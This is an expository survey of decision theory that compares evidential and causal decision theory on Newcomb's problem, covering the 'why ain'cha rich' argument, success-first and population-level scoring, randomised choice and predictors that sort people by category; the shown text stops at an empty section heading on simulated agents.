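# Decision theories and predictors: whether doing well against a predictor costs performance in other problems

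## Newcomb's problem and the theories it divides

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Decision theorists mostly accept its central rule, which is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about how to calculate that expectation. The disagreement becomes apparent when a predictor, which may be a person or a machine, forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly before she chooses. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. The two leading theories of rational choice give opposite answers to it, and on the usual numbers, followers of one theory end up with ninety times as much money as followers of the other. Decision theorists still dispute whether the extra money shows anything about the theories, and whether a theory that earns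 it must do worse in other problems.

### Acts, states and expected utility

An agent facing a decision chooses among several acts. The act and the state of the world, meaning everything else that affects the result, together determine the outcome. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The money problems below use dollars as the measure of utility, so a million dollars is worth exactly a thousand times as much as a thousand.

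The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* starts with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. This reasoning is mistaken because studying raises his chance of passing. Suppose a pass is worth 100 to him, the effort of studying reduces his utility by 10, and his chance of passing is 80% if he studies and 30% if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying has 0.3 × 100 = 30.

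That sum uses the probability of passing *given* that he studies, and "given" can mean two things. In evidential decision theory (EDT) it means ordinary conditional probability, the confidence the agent would have in a state on learning that she had performed the act:

EDT: expected utility of A = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S), summed over the states S.

Conditional probability picks up every correlation, whatever lies behind it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads as well, though the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal decision theorists think that a choice should ignore correlations of this sort. In causal decision theory (CDT) the probability of anything the act cannot affect stays the same whichever act the agent is considering. One standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher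 David Lewis, is:

CDT: expected utility of A = Σ P(K) × U(A and K), summed over the hypotheses K.

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. This formula differs from the evidential one only in that the probability of K is not conditional on A.

For the student it makes no difference. Say there is a 30% chance that he would pass either way, a 50% chance that he would pass only if he studied, and a 20% chance that he would fail either way. The expected value of studying is 0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and that of not studying is 0.3 × 100 = 30, as before. Studying is correlated with passing because it helps him pass, so the evidence and the causal influence match.

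Call a problem *ordinary* if nothing that matters to the payoff depends on a forecast of the agent, or is correlated with her choice in any other way except through the choice's effects. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, show that the two formulas return the same value whenever the act itself causes every correlation between it and the rest of the world. (Not everyone thinks the peace is complete even there. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT cannot model some everyday cases in which the best act is one with no influence on the desired outcome, though his complaint is mainly about the inferences EDT allows and only secondarily about its verdicts.)

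### Two boxes and a forecast

The physicist William Newcomb thought up the problem in 1960 but never published it. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asked readers to imagine having enormous confidence in a being's power to predict their choices. Later writers put a number on that confidence. This report uses Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which sets it at 99%.

An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and gone away. It put the million in box B if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and that the forecast matches the choice 99% of the time.

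| | Forecast: one box (B is full) | Forecast: two boxes (B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT works out what each choice would be a sign of. If she one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

If she two-boxes, it is 99% likely to be empty:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

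So she takes one box. These are also the averages that one-boxers and two-boxers would collect if many of them faced such a predictor.

The predictor need not be anywhere near this good. Let the accuracy be p, the same for both choices. One-boxing has the higher evidential expectation when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so the condition becomes (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, or p > 0.5005. A predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss can meet this condition. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the general requirement that accuracy exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Lewis defines accuracy as the average of the predictor's accuracy on one-boxers and its accuracy on two-boxers, which may differ widely. For example, a predictor that recognises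 every one-boxer but mistakes 99 in 100 two-boxers for one-boxers has an average accuracy of 50.5%, and one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, at $1,000,000 against $991,000.

"Right 99% of the time" is also ambiguous. The formula needs the probability of the forecast given the choice, but a track record might instead give the probability of the choice given the forecast. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright relay the philosopher Isaac Levi's warning that neither probability determines the other. Suppose a predictor forecasts one-boxing for 900 people and two-boxing for 100, and 90% of each group behave as forecast. Of the 180 people who two-box, 90 were forecast to one-box and find the million, so the predictor is wrong about half of the two-boxers despite its 90% record.

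Let q be the agent's probability that box B is full. Her choice cannot affect what the predictor has already done, so causal decision theory uses the same q for both options. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

A follower of CDT who knows how she chooses expects the predictor to have foreseen that she would take both boxes, so she puts q at about 1%. She then values two-boxing at $11,000, as a follower of EDT would. They disagree only about the value of one-boxing, which she puts at $10,000 and the follower of EDT puts at $990,000.

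### The case for taking both boxes

A simpler argument, which needs no probabilities, underlies the causal calculation. The million is either already in box B or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only box B yields nothing. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. When one act is better than another in every possible state, and the agent can't influence which state is actual, she should choose the better act, so she should take both boxes. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* uses the same premises, that whether the million is there is settled and outside the agent's causal influence, and that she prefers two-boxing whether or not it is there.

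Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. The student also argued from dominance, but he went wrong because the states he listed, passing and failing, depended on whether he studied, which is why the clause about influence is needed. Schmidtz and Wright show how much that clause matters by dividing the same problem into states according to whether the forecast was right, rather than what it was. If it was right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. If it was wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing $1,001,000. Neither act dominates under this division, and with a 99% chance that the forecast was right, one-boxing looks obviously better.

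The states she should list depend on how she reads the rule that dominance reasoning is safe only over states that do not depend on the act. "Depend" is ambiguous in the same way "given" was. Whether the forecast is right is statistically independent of her choice, since the chance is 99% either way, but it depends causally on her choice, because the forecast is already fixed and her choice makes it right or wrong. The content of the forecast is causally independent of her choice but strongly correlated with it. Each side can therefore say that its own table obeys the rule and the other side's breaks it, and I don't see how the tables alone could settle the matter.

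Causal theorists are moved by a kind of case that has no predictor. Nozick imagined Joe, who knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease whose gene also inclines people towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic, but choosing an athletic career would be evidence that Tom is his father and that Joe is free of the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to give up the academic career for that reason, since nothing he does now can change who his father is. Two-boxers likewise argue that nothing they choose now can change what is in box B. One-boxers can answer that a gene is not a forecast of Joe's reasoning, or that Joe already has, from his own inclinations, any evidence his choice of career could give him.

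Lewis pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, so the dispute can arise without a being with uncanny powers. Two people sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 or decline it. Each receives a million if and only if the *other* declines. If the two think alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's and can serve as a prediction of it. The timing of the choices doesn't matter, provided that neither influences the other. The threshold is the same 50.05%, which a moderately similar stranger might well meet.

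Some writers reply that the problem has no single answer because it can be stated in more than one way. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the two camps are playing different games. The one-boxer treats the link from choice to forecast as fixed and supposes that she can set the overall chance of each choice. The two-boxer treats the chance of each forecast as fixed and supposes that she can choose independently of it. Wolpert and Benford prove that these suppositions cannot both hold in general, and conclude that the paradox disappears once the game is specified. The proof is sound, but the two-boxer they describe claims more than a causal theorist has to. Her argument requires only that her choice have no influence on the forecast. She can grant that the two are correlated at 99%, as a follower of CDT does when she expects to leave with $11,000.

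### What it would mean for a theory to be best

One-boxers argue that their choice makes people richer, and two-boxers reply, as Lewis does in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, that the predictor reserved the riches for the irrational. Whichever side is right, we can compare the theories by the average payoff to agents who follow them, supposing that they face the problem many times. This average differs from the expected utility that an agent computes while choosing. Followers of CDT compute that two-boxing is the better act, but they average $979,000 less than followers of EDT.

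Theory X *dominates* theory Y over a class of problems if X's followers can expect to earn at least as much as Y's in every problem and more in at least one. (This is dominance between theories, whereas the argument for two boxes concerned dominance between acts.) Over a class that holds only Newcomb's problem and the student's exam, EDT dominates CDT, because the two tie on the exam and EDT earns more from the boxes. EDT would no longer dominate if the class also included a problem in which its followers earn less than CDT's, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that the literature has long contained problems of both sorts. Their functional decision theory is meant to do well in both. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs, including inside a predictor.

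So whether one theory can be best depends on the range of problems. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory can be best in every problem, since a mind reader could pay a million dollars to exactly those agents who follow EDT, and no rival could match them. A theory might still be best in every *fair* problem, which is roughly one that rewards agents for what they do or would do and not for the theory they use to decide. The exact definition of fairness is disputed, and it greatly affects whether any theory can be best in this sense.

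Or it might mean best *on average*, under some weighting of problems by how often they come up or how much they matter. Suppose that a fraction w of the problems an agent faces are Newcomb's and the rest are of a kind in which following EDT costs her L dollars compared with following CDT. EDT comes out ahead when

w × $979,000 > (1 − w) × L.

If L is $1,000, the break-even point is one Newcomb problem in every 980 problems. If L is $979,000, it is one in two. An agent who expects never to meet a predictor, or a person enough like herself, sets w at zero, so the winnings from box B don't affect her comparison. No weights are needed when one theory dominates another over a class of problems, because the dominant theory does at least as well under any weighting of that class.

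## Whether higher payoffs show that a theory is better

Comparing theories by what their followers earn assumes that earnings are the right score, and one-boxers have long thought that they are. Lewis reported their taunt, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and philosophers now use its last three words as the name of an argument against CDT. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, sets out a short version:

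1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher expected return than two-boxing.
2. A choice is rational if and only if no alternative has a higher expected return.
3. So in Newcomb's problem one-boxing is rational and two-boxing is not.

Nobody disputes the first premise. But "expected return" here is expected utility as EDT calculates it, so the premise that ties rationality to expected return assumes what a causal theorist denies. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. On this version, followers of EDT end up richer on average, and the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't, so we should believe that explanation. To resist this version, a two-boxer needs another explanation of why followers of EDT end up richer.

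*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Erica argues that bad luck doesn't explain why Chloe ends up poorer. If a choice is rational once, it is rational every time the same choice comes up, and over many rounds a player's average return almost certainly comes close to her expected return. Chloe could therefore have predicted that she would end up poorer.

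### Riches reserved for the irrational

Lewis argues that the predictor reserved the million for the irrational, so two-boxers never had a choice about it. He wrote that irrationality is "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that it causes the money to appear. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that the predictor responds to a forecast of one-boxing, and would do so whether or not one-boxing was rational. Two-boxers may therefore say that the predictor enriches people who go on to choose irrationally, but not that it rewards them *for* being irrational.

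Lewis wanted one-boxers to admit at least that a predictor could make irrational people rich, but he found, to his regret, that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave the million for anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. It cannot carry out this policy. If EDT counted one-boxing as irrational, one-boxing would be strong evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing. If EDT ranked the two equally, the predictor would never leave a million, so two-boxing would be better by $1,000 and they would not be equal.

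So nobody can knowingly face a choice in which a predictor richly rewards people in advance for choosing what EDT forbids. A one-boxer can consistently go on believing that foreseeable riches are a sign of rationality, and Lewis called the result a standoff. But his proof covers only a single choice. It doesn't rule out sequences of choices in which followers of EDT predictably end up poorer than followers of CDT, and *Why ain't evidentialists rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes one.

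### Whether the players had equal opportunities

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) describes a related reply that he calls the opportunity defence and traces to the philosopher James Joyce. The reply is that one-boxers and two-boxers do not get the same offer, because before they choose, the box is already empty for most two-boxers and already holds $1 million for most one-boxers. Greene quotes Joyce's version of the problem, in which a psychologist who predicts people well stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. Last Friday, he paid $1 million into your account if he expected you to refuse. Refusing the money on Monday does not change your balance.

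Wells supports the defence with an analogy. An observer looks at each player the day before they choose, and puts $1 million in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers will be far richer, but nobody would credit their wealth to their choices, since each of them gave up $1,000 by leaving the other box. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan, one-boxers are likewise rich because they tend to have the feature that the scan detects.

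The analogy is weaker than it looks, because players know the colour of their own eyes. As Wells notes, they therefore learn nothing new about the box from one-boxing, so EDT recommends two-boxing in that game as well. A one-boxer can agree that getting richer doesn't show that a player chose better when the players have different evidence about what is on offer, and Gallow's Erica does. In a game where both boxes are transparent, she sees an empty box and takes both, while a player named Fred sees the million and leaves the thousand behind. Fred ends up richer, but Erica still thinks he chose badly. She claims only that riches are a fair test between people with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.

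Giving both players the same boxes also makes the predictor unreliable for one of them. If a committed one-boxer played the rounds that a two-boxer would face, Box B would be full in only 1% of them, so the predictor would be wrong about the one-boxer 99% of the time. Erica objects to such comparisons because one player is predictable and the other is not. It is hard to see how a two-boxer could avoid this objection while keeping the boxes equal, since an accurate predictor gives the two players different boxes in Newcomb's problem.

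Wells responds with a two-stage game in which a fair coin fixes the prizes, so that everyone has the same opportunities. By his calculation, followers of EDT lose $1,000 a round on average and followers of CDT gain $1,000. Ahmed disputes this in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*. He distinguishes four decision problems that Wells's description could mean, and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though typically with better opportunities. He also offers a different case in which followers of CDT have equal opportunities and do worse. So even with equal opportunity as a shared standard, Wells and Ahmed do not agree on which theory does better.

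In his earlier paper, Ahmed argues against the defence in a different way, by asking what it takes to lack an opportunity. He uses a kind of case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a pattern that always appears before Jones votes for a certain candidate. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will intervene and make Jones vote the other way. The pattern never appears, so Black never intervenes. Many philosophers still say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for that candidate.

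Ahmed then changes the voting machine so that button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that always precedes pressing M, Black resets the machine so that either button pays an extra million. Jones knows this. Pressing M amounts to one-boxing and pressing O to two-boxing. By the reasoning about the vote, Jones has no opportunity to press M without getting a million. Nothing stops him from pressing M, so he can get a million, and he can't complain of lacking the opportunity if he presses O and gets $1,000.

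Ahmed claims only that anyone who thinks Frankfurt's Jones lacks an opportunity must give up the opportunity defence in this game. A two-boxer could reply that if the pattern was absent, Jones could not have pressed M at that moment. But then she would have to say that the people who went home with $1,000 could not have one-boxed, which would make it odd to praise them for choosing correctly.

### Counting only the wealth a choice creates

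Gallow's Chloe eventually stops trying to equalise the boxes and lets each player face the boxes that player would expect to find. She instead scores an option by what it earns minus what the alternative would have earned in the same rounds. Similarly, an heir's large fortune does not show that he invests well, because most of it may have come from his father. To judge his investing, we need to know how much his own choices increased or reduced the fortune.

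Erica suggests measuring the change in each player's fortune instead. By that measure, one-boxing raises hers by $1 million. Chloe answers with a version in which the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account the day before. Leaving the $1,000 behind would then not change Erica's fortune, even though the two versions seem to pose the same choice.

Chloe needs her score to work for two other games from the same dialogue. In one, the player opens a black or a white door, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind the door it expects her not to open. In the other, she takes one of two envelopes. Envelope Y holds $20. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has put $100 in envelope X if it expected her to take Y, and has left X empty otherwise.

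| Choice | Average payoff | What the alternative would average in the same rounds | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box (99% accuracy) | $990,000 | $991,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both boxes (99% accuracy) | $11,000 | $10,000 | +$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Chloe chooses the option that wastes least. The two doors tie by this rule, so either is permissible, whereas a rule against every choice that does worse than its alternative would have done would condemn both. But with the envelopes, her rule requires taking X, which averages $10, instead of Y, which averages $20. She accepts this and says that being rational can make someone poor.

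Earlier in the conversation, Chloe had tried scoring players as if the predictor could not foresee their choices. Scored this way, a player who takes X seven times in eight gets $20, as much as anyone could get in her rounds. That player would actually average $11.25, and Chloe drops the idea because she knows that the predictor can foresee her choices.

The measure of wealth created is coherent, but it won't change anyone's mind, because whether the million counts as an inheritance is the original question. Erica agrees that leaving the thousand behind does not cause the million to be there, but she thinks it is *evidence* of the million, and that this is enough for her to take credit for it.

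### Success across many problems

Greene agrees with one-boxers that riches matter, but doesn't think that their riches support EDT. Suppose the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. Her choice is then no longer evidence about whether the million is there, so EDT tells her to take both boxes, as CDT does. An accurate predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories usually find no million. Someone whose theory recommends one-boxing even here usually finds it, and can use the one-boxers' argument from riches against both EDT and CDT. Because EDT's success in Newcomb's problem does not generalise, Greene wants a "success-first" theory that succeeds more generally.

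He treats the comparison of theories as an experiment, like a drug trial, except that we work out the results from the description of the problem. An experimenter varies one thing, controls for the rest and compares average outcomes. If we vary the *act* and hold the forecast fixed, two-boxing adds $1,000. If we vary the *theory* an agent adopts before the forecast, the forecast changes too, and an agent with a one-boxing theory gets the million. On this view, both camps can reason causally and still disagree, because they vary different things.

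To compare decision theories fairly, Greene gives every agent accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation. He admits only problems that are fair in the rough sense given earlier, because tying payoffs to the theory itself would be like poisoning the treated patients in a trial of a flu drug. He tests theories rather than acts because limited abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals, and it would be strange if her rationality did too. Once we remove the other differences, whoever tends to do best should be the most rational.

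This argument depends heavily on what counts as luck. Wells treats finding an empty box as a circumstance that a fair comparison should remove, while Greene treats it as a result of the theory being tested. A causal theorist can also accept the outcome of Greene's experiment but deny that it bears on the choice. She may agree that adopting a one-boxing theory last year would have made her rich, and still say that taking both boxes today makes her $1,000 richer than taking one would. Greene ultimately justifies his approach by saying that theories are the right thing to vary, which is the claim she disputes.

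The timing of the prediction also matters. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can influence it. Greene says that such a game tests whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. So two games with the same boxes, accuracy and evidence can differ in whether they test a theory.

The same difficulty affects the success-first theories that Greene examines. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed following whatever plan was best at some earlier time, but did not say which time. If that time is after the forecast, the best plan is to two-box. Edward McClennen's agents stick to resolutions they have actually made, which doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes. Christopher Meacham's agents follow the strategy they would have chosen from their initial beliefs, before any evidence. On a causal reading, they then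 have to know how likely it was, given only those beliefs, that the forecast was still to come. If the predictor is nearly perfect and that probability is below about 0.001, they two-box. Greene finds none of the three theories entirely satisfactory.

A claim that a theory's success generalises also needs to specify a range of problems. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every admissible problem, and Weatherson claims that for almost any pair of theories there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. If they are right, even a success-first theory can be best only over a limited range of problems or under a particular weighting of them. EDT's failure with transparent boxes shows that it isn't the most successful theory over a range that includes them, but doesn't show which theory is.

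### Imposing a theory on a whole population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors declare winners in Newcomb's problem without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. He takes the viewpoint of an official who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education, and who wants the highest average utility. His measure, E(U(d)), is the mean utility that people would have if the official set everyone's theory to d. For Newcomb's problem it comes to:

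E(U(d)) = x × p(A(d) = 1) + z × (1 − p(Y(d) = 1)).

- x is the small prize, $1,000, and z is the large one, $1,000,000.
- A(d) is the act that a person would choose under theory d, with 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing. So p(A(d) = 1) is the proportion of people who would take both boxes.
- Y(d) is the forecast that the predictor would make about that person under theory d, again with 1 for two-boxing. So 1 − p(Y(d) = 1) is the proportion who would find the million.

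If the official imposes CDT, everyone two-boxes, and the mean is $1,000 plus a million times the proportion whose box is full. If the official imposes EDT, everyone one-boxes, as long as the predictor's record is good enough for EDT to recommend it, and the mean is just a million times that proportion. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast: Δ = p(Y(CDT) = 1) − p(Y(EDT) = 1). Subtracting one mean from the other gives

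CDT's lead over EDT = $1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000.

CDT therefore does better only if Δ is below 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001, which means that the change of theory alters the forecast for fewer than one person in a thousand. A predictor who ignores people's theories makes the same forecasts whichever theory the official imposes, so Δ is 0 and people average $1,000 more under CDT. A predictor who tracks the theory with 99% accuracy forecasts two-boxing for 99% of people under CDT and 1% under EDT, so Δ is 0.98 and people average $979,000 more under EDT.

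Sjölander also proposes his own theory, personal decision theory, on which each agent chooses the act she expects to be best for her. He defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average effect in the population. Suppose 60% of people get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from not smoking, and the other 40% get the reverse. If everyone follows CDT in his sense, they all smoke and the mean utility is 0.6, whereas if everyone follows personal decision theory, each person does what suits her and the mean is 1.

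Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory under two assumptions. The first is that agents have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to consider. For personal decision theory, this means knowing exactly what each act would bring them personally. The second is that a theory affects utility only through the act it recommends. The result is hardly surprising, since agents who know exactly what they would get from each act can choose the one that is best for them. Many causal theorists would also say that their theory already concerns the agent's own prospects, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have read causal decision theory that way.

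His optimality theorem does not apply to Newcomb's problem when the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's theory, because the theory then affects utility through the forecast as well as through the act. Personal decision theory two-boxes. If the predictor treats its followers and CDT's alike, it does as well as CDT and falls short of EDT by the same $979,000.

Sjölander also notes that a *stochastic* theory, which two-boxes with some probability p, might beat both EDT and CDT. Let q(p) be the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for someone who follows this theory. The mean payoff is then 1,000 × p + 1,000,000 × (1 − q(p)), and he looks for the best p where a small increase in p raises q(p) by one-thousandth as much. This gives a maximum only if q rises more steeply as p grows; if q rises less steeply, the same condition gives the worst mixture. If q(p) were p², the best policy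 would be to two-box once in 2,000 times, which would beat constant one-boxing by an average of 25 cents.

### What each score holds fixed

Lewis, Joyce and Wells hold the contents of the boxes fixed. Chloe's measure of wealth created also holds them fixed within each player's own rounds. The "why ain'cha rich?" argument holds the agent's evidence fixed and lets the contents vary with the choice. Greene and Sjölander hold the predictor's forecasting method fixed and let the forecasts vary with the theory if the method is sensitive to it.

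| Held fixed | One-boxing averages | Two-boxing averages |
|---|---|---|
| The boxes that a two-boxer would find | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| The boxes that a one-boxer would find | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| The agent's evidence, with 99% accuracy | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The method of a predictor who tracks theories at 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The method of a predictor who ignores theories and fills half the boxes | $500,000 | $501,000 |

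Evidence and method give the same figures when the predictor tracks theories, but they can give different figures when it tracks something else. A predictor might look only at an inherited trait that people cannot detect in themselves. Suppose half the population has the trait, and 99% of those people one-box, while 99% of the others two-box. The predictor's record is then 99% for both choices, and one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers. An agent who goes by that record and follows EDT will one-box. But if an official converted everyone to EDT, half the population would still have the trait, the predictor would fill the same boxes as before, and the average person would be $1,000 poorer than if the official had converted everyone to CDT. We therefore can't tell from a 99% accuracy rate alone whether a predictor tracks theories or a trait like this one.

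## Predictors that can be fooled, and predictors that simulate the agent

In most of the games so far, the agent has settled on one box or two, and the predictor has forecast which. She could instead leave the choice to a chance device whose result nobody can foresee, such as a Geiger counter, as in Sjölander's stochastic theory. The predictor can then work out her odds but not her choice, and her earnings depend on how it responds to the odds. If the predictor makes its forecasts by simulating the agent, even a causal reasoner may have grounds for taking one box, because she might be the simulation.

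### Leaving the choice to chance

Let m be the agent's probability of one-boxing, and suppose that the predictor reads m correctly and fills box B whenever m is above one half. An agent with m = 0.51 always finds the million, and in 49% of plays she takes the other $1,000 as well. She averages

$1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000 = $1,000,490.

Her average payoff approaches $1,000,500 as m gets closer to one half, but at exactly one half the box is empty. The mixture still does better than constant one-boxing when the predictor makes errors. If it misreads a random 1% of agents, the mixture averages $990,490 and constant one-boxing $990,000. If mixtures count as options, EDT ranks this one above plain one-boxing, since choosing it suggests that the box is full. CDT still prefers two-boxing, because any chance of leaving the $1,000 behind lowers the causal expectation, whatever the box holds.

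Only someone who will abide by the device's result gets the gain. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. A woman who knows that she has settled on 0.8 also knows that her box is full. If the device then comes up "one box", she is sure that taking both would bring her $1,000 more, so EDT and CDT both recommend it. But if she takes both, she never had an 80% chance of one-boxing, and a predictor who reads people well would have left the box empty.

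Small changes to the rules make randomising unprofitable. Nozick stipulated in an endnote that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a less arbitrary rule, in which the predictor fills the box with the same probability that the agent one-boxes. Each percentage point the agent adds to her probability of two-boxing then earns her an extra $10 on average and costs her $10,000.

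| Predictor's rule | Always one-boxes | One-boxes with probability 0.51 | Always two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills B if one-boxing is likelier than not | $1,000,000 | $1,000,490 | $1,000 |
| Leaves B empty for anyone who randomises | $1,000,000 | $490 | $1,000 |
| Fills B with the agent's own probability of one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $510,490 | $1,000 |

Sjölander's condition explains the pattern. Randomising pays where a small chance of two-boxing raises the chance of an empty box by less than a thousandth as much. (Against a hostile predictor it can serve as protection, as the Adversarial Offer will show.)

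A predictor may also have to estimate the agent's odds from incomplete evidence. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, considers one who has all the agent's evidence and more, and who fills the box with its own estimated probability that she will one-box. She isn't certain what she will do. Hoang proves that her better choice, judged by conditional expectation, depends on how much she thinks the extra evidence reveals. Let a be her own probability of one-boxing and w the predictor's, which she doesn't know. Bayes' rule then gives

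chance of a full box if she one-boxes − chance if she two-boxes = Var(w) / (a × (1 − a)).

Var(w) is the variance of w, which measures how far the extra evidence is likely to move the predictor's estimate away from hers. One-boxing is better when the difference is above 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Suppose a is 0.5. If the extra evidence is equally likely to move the estimate to 0.4 or 0.6, the difference is 0.04 and one-boxing is $39,000 ahead. If it is equally likely to move the estimate to 0.49 or 0.51, the difference is 0.0004 and two-boxing is $600 ahead. So even an evidential reasoner should take both boxes if she thinks the predictor knows barely more about her than she does.

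### Newcomb problems that someone could stage

Neal, a statistician, cares more about how a predictor gets its accuracy than about how accurate it is. He argues that a predictor can be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices without having exotic powers. A rich and unscrupulous experimenter could sort people by traits such as birthplace, height and education, and find out how often the people in each category one-box. Hypothetical questions would be a poor guide to what people actually do, so the experimenter puts a sample of people through a sham game in which bribed witnesses vouch for the predictor. If the results can't support forecasts as accurate as the witnesses claimed, the experimenter tries again with a lower claim until the claimed accuracy matches what the forecasts can achieve, so that later participants who believe the claim are right.

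One of his examples divides people into two categories. The larger contains 80% of people, of whom 5% one-box, and the smaller contains the other 20%, of whom 55% one-box. A predictor that forecast the majority choice in each category would be correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these two rates equal, the predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then correct for 77% of both groups, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing. The average payoffs, to the nearest thousand dollars, are as follows.

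| | Chance that B is full | One-boxers average | Two-boxers average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller category | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 31% | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Within each category, two-boxers do $1,000 better than one-boxers because the predictor treats both groups the same way. But one-boxers do far better across the whole population because 11 in 15 of them come from the smaller category.

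This is not a Newcomb problem for participants who know both their category and how the predictor treats it. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as it does in Wells's game with blue-eyed players. Neal takes an example from a story by other philosophers, in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so before choosing she can infer that the opaque box is empty.

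Neal thinks that participants who lack such knowledge should take both boxes too. He argues this using an "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody and fills everyone's box B if most of the population would one-box. Participants know only that the proportion of one-boxers is, say, either 80% or 20%. Someone who considers herself typical, and starts with no idea which figure is right, should treat her own choice as 80% reliable evidence of what the majority does. Under EDT, she should therefore one-box. But everyone's box B has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply.

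He argues that prediction by category differs mainly in having more complicated causes. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might be using church membership, library loans or bowling scores, and the participant doesn't know which. She would take both boxes whatever she learned about why her choice is correlated with the forecast, so she should take both without finding out.

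Ahmed had already rejected this kind of argument. Before the participant learns the explanation, her choice is a sign of what the box holds, and afterwards it isn't. For a follower of EDT these are two different problems, which can have different answers. Neal suspects that one-boxers are misled because the real causes are too many and too obscure to picture. That would explain why they were mistaken, but it doesn't show that they are. He has a better argument, which is that his predictor tracks people's categories and not their theories, so two-boxing does better on Sjölander's measure, as it did with the inherited trait.

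### An agent who may be the simulation

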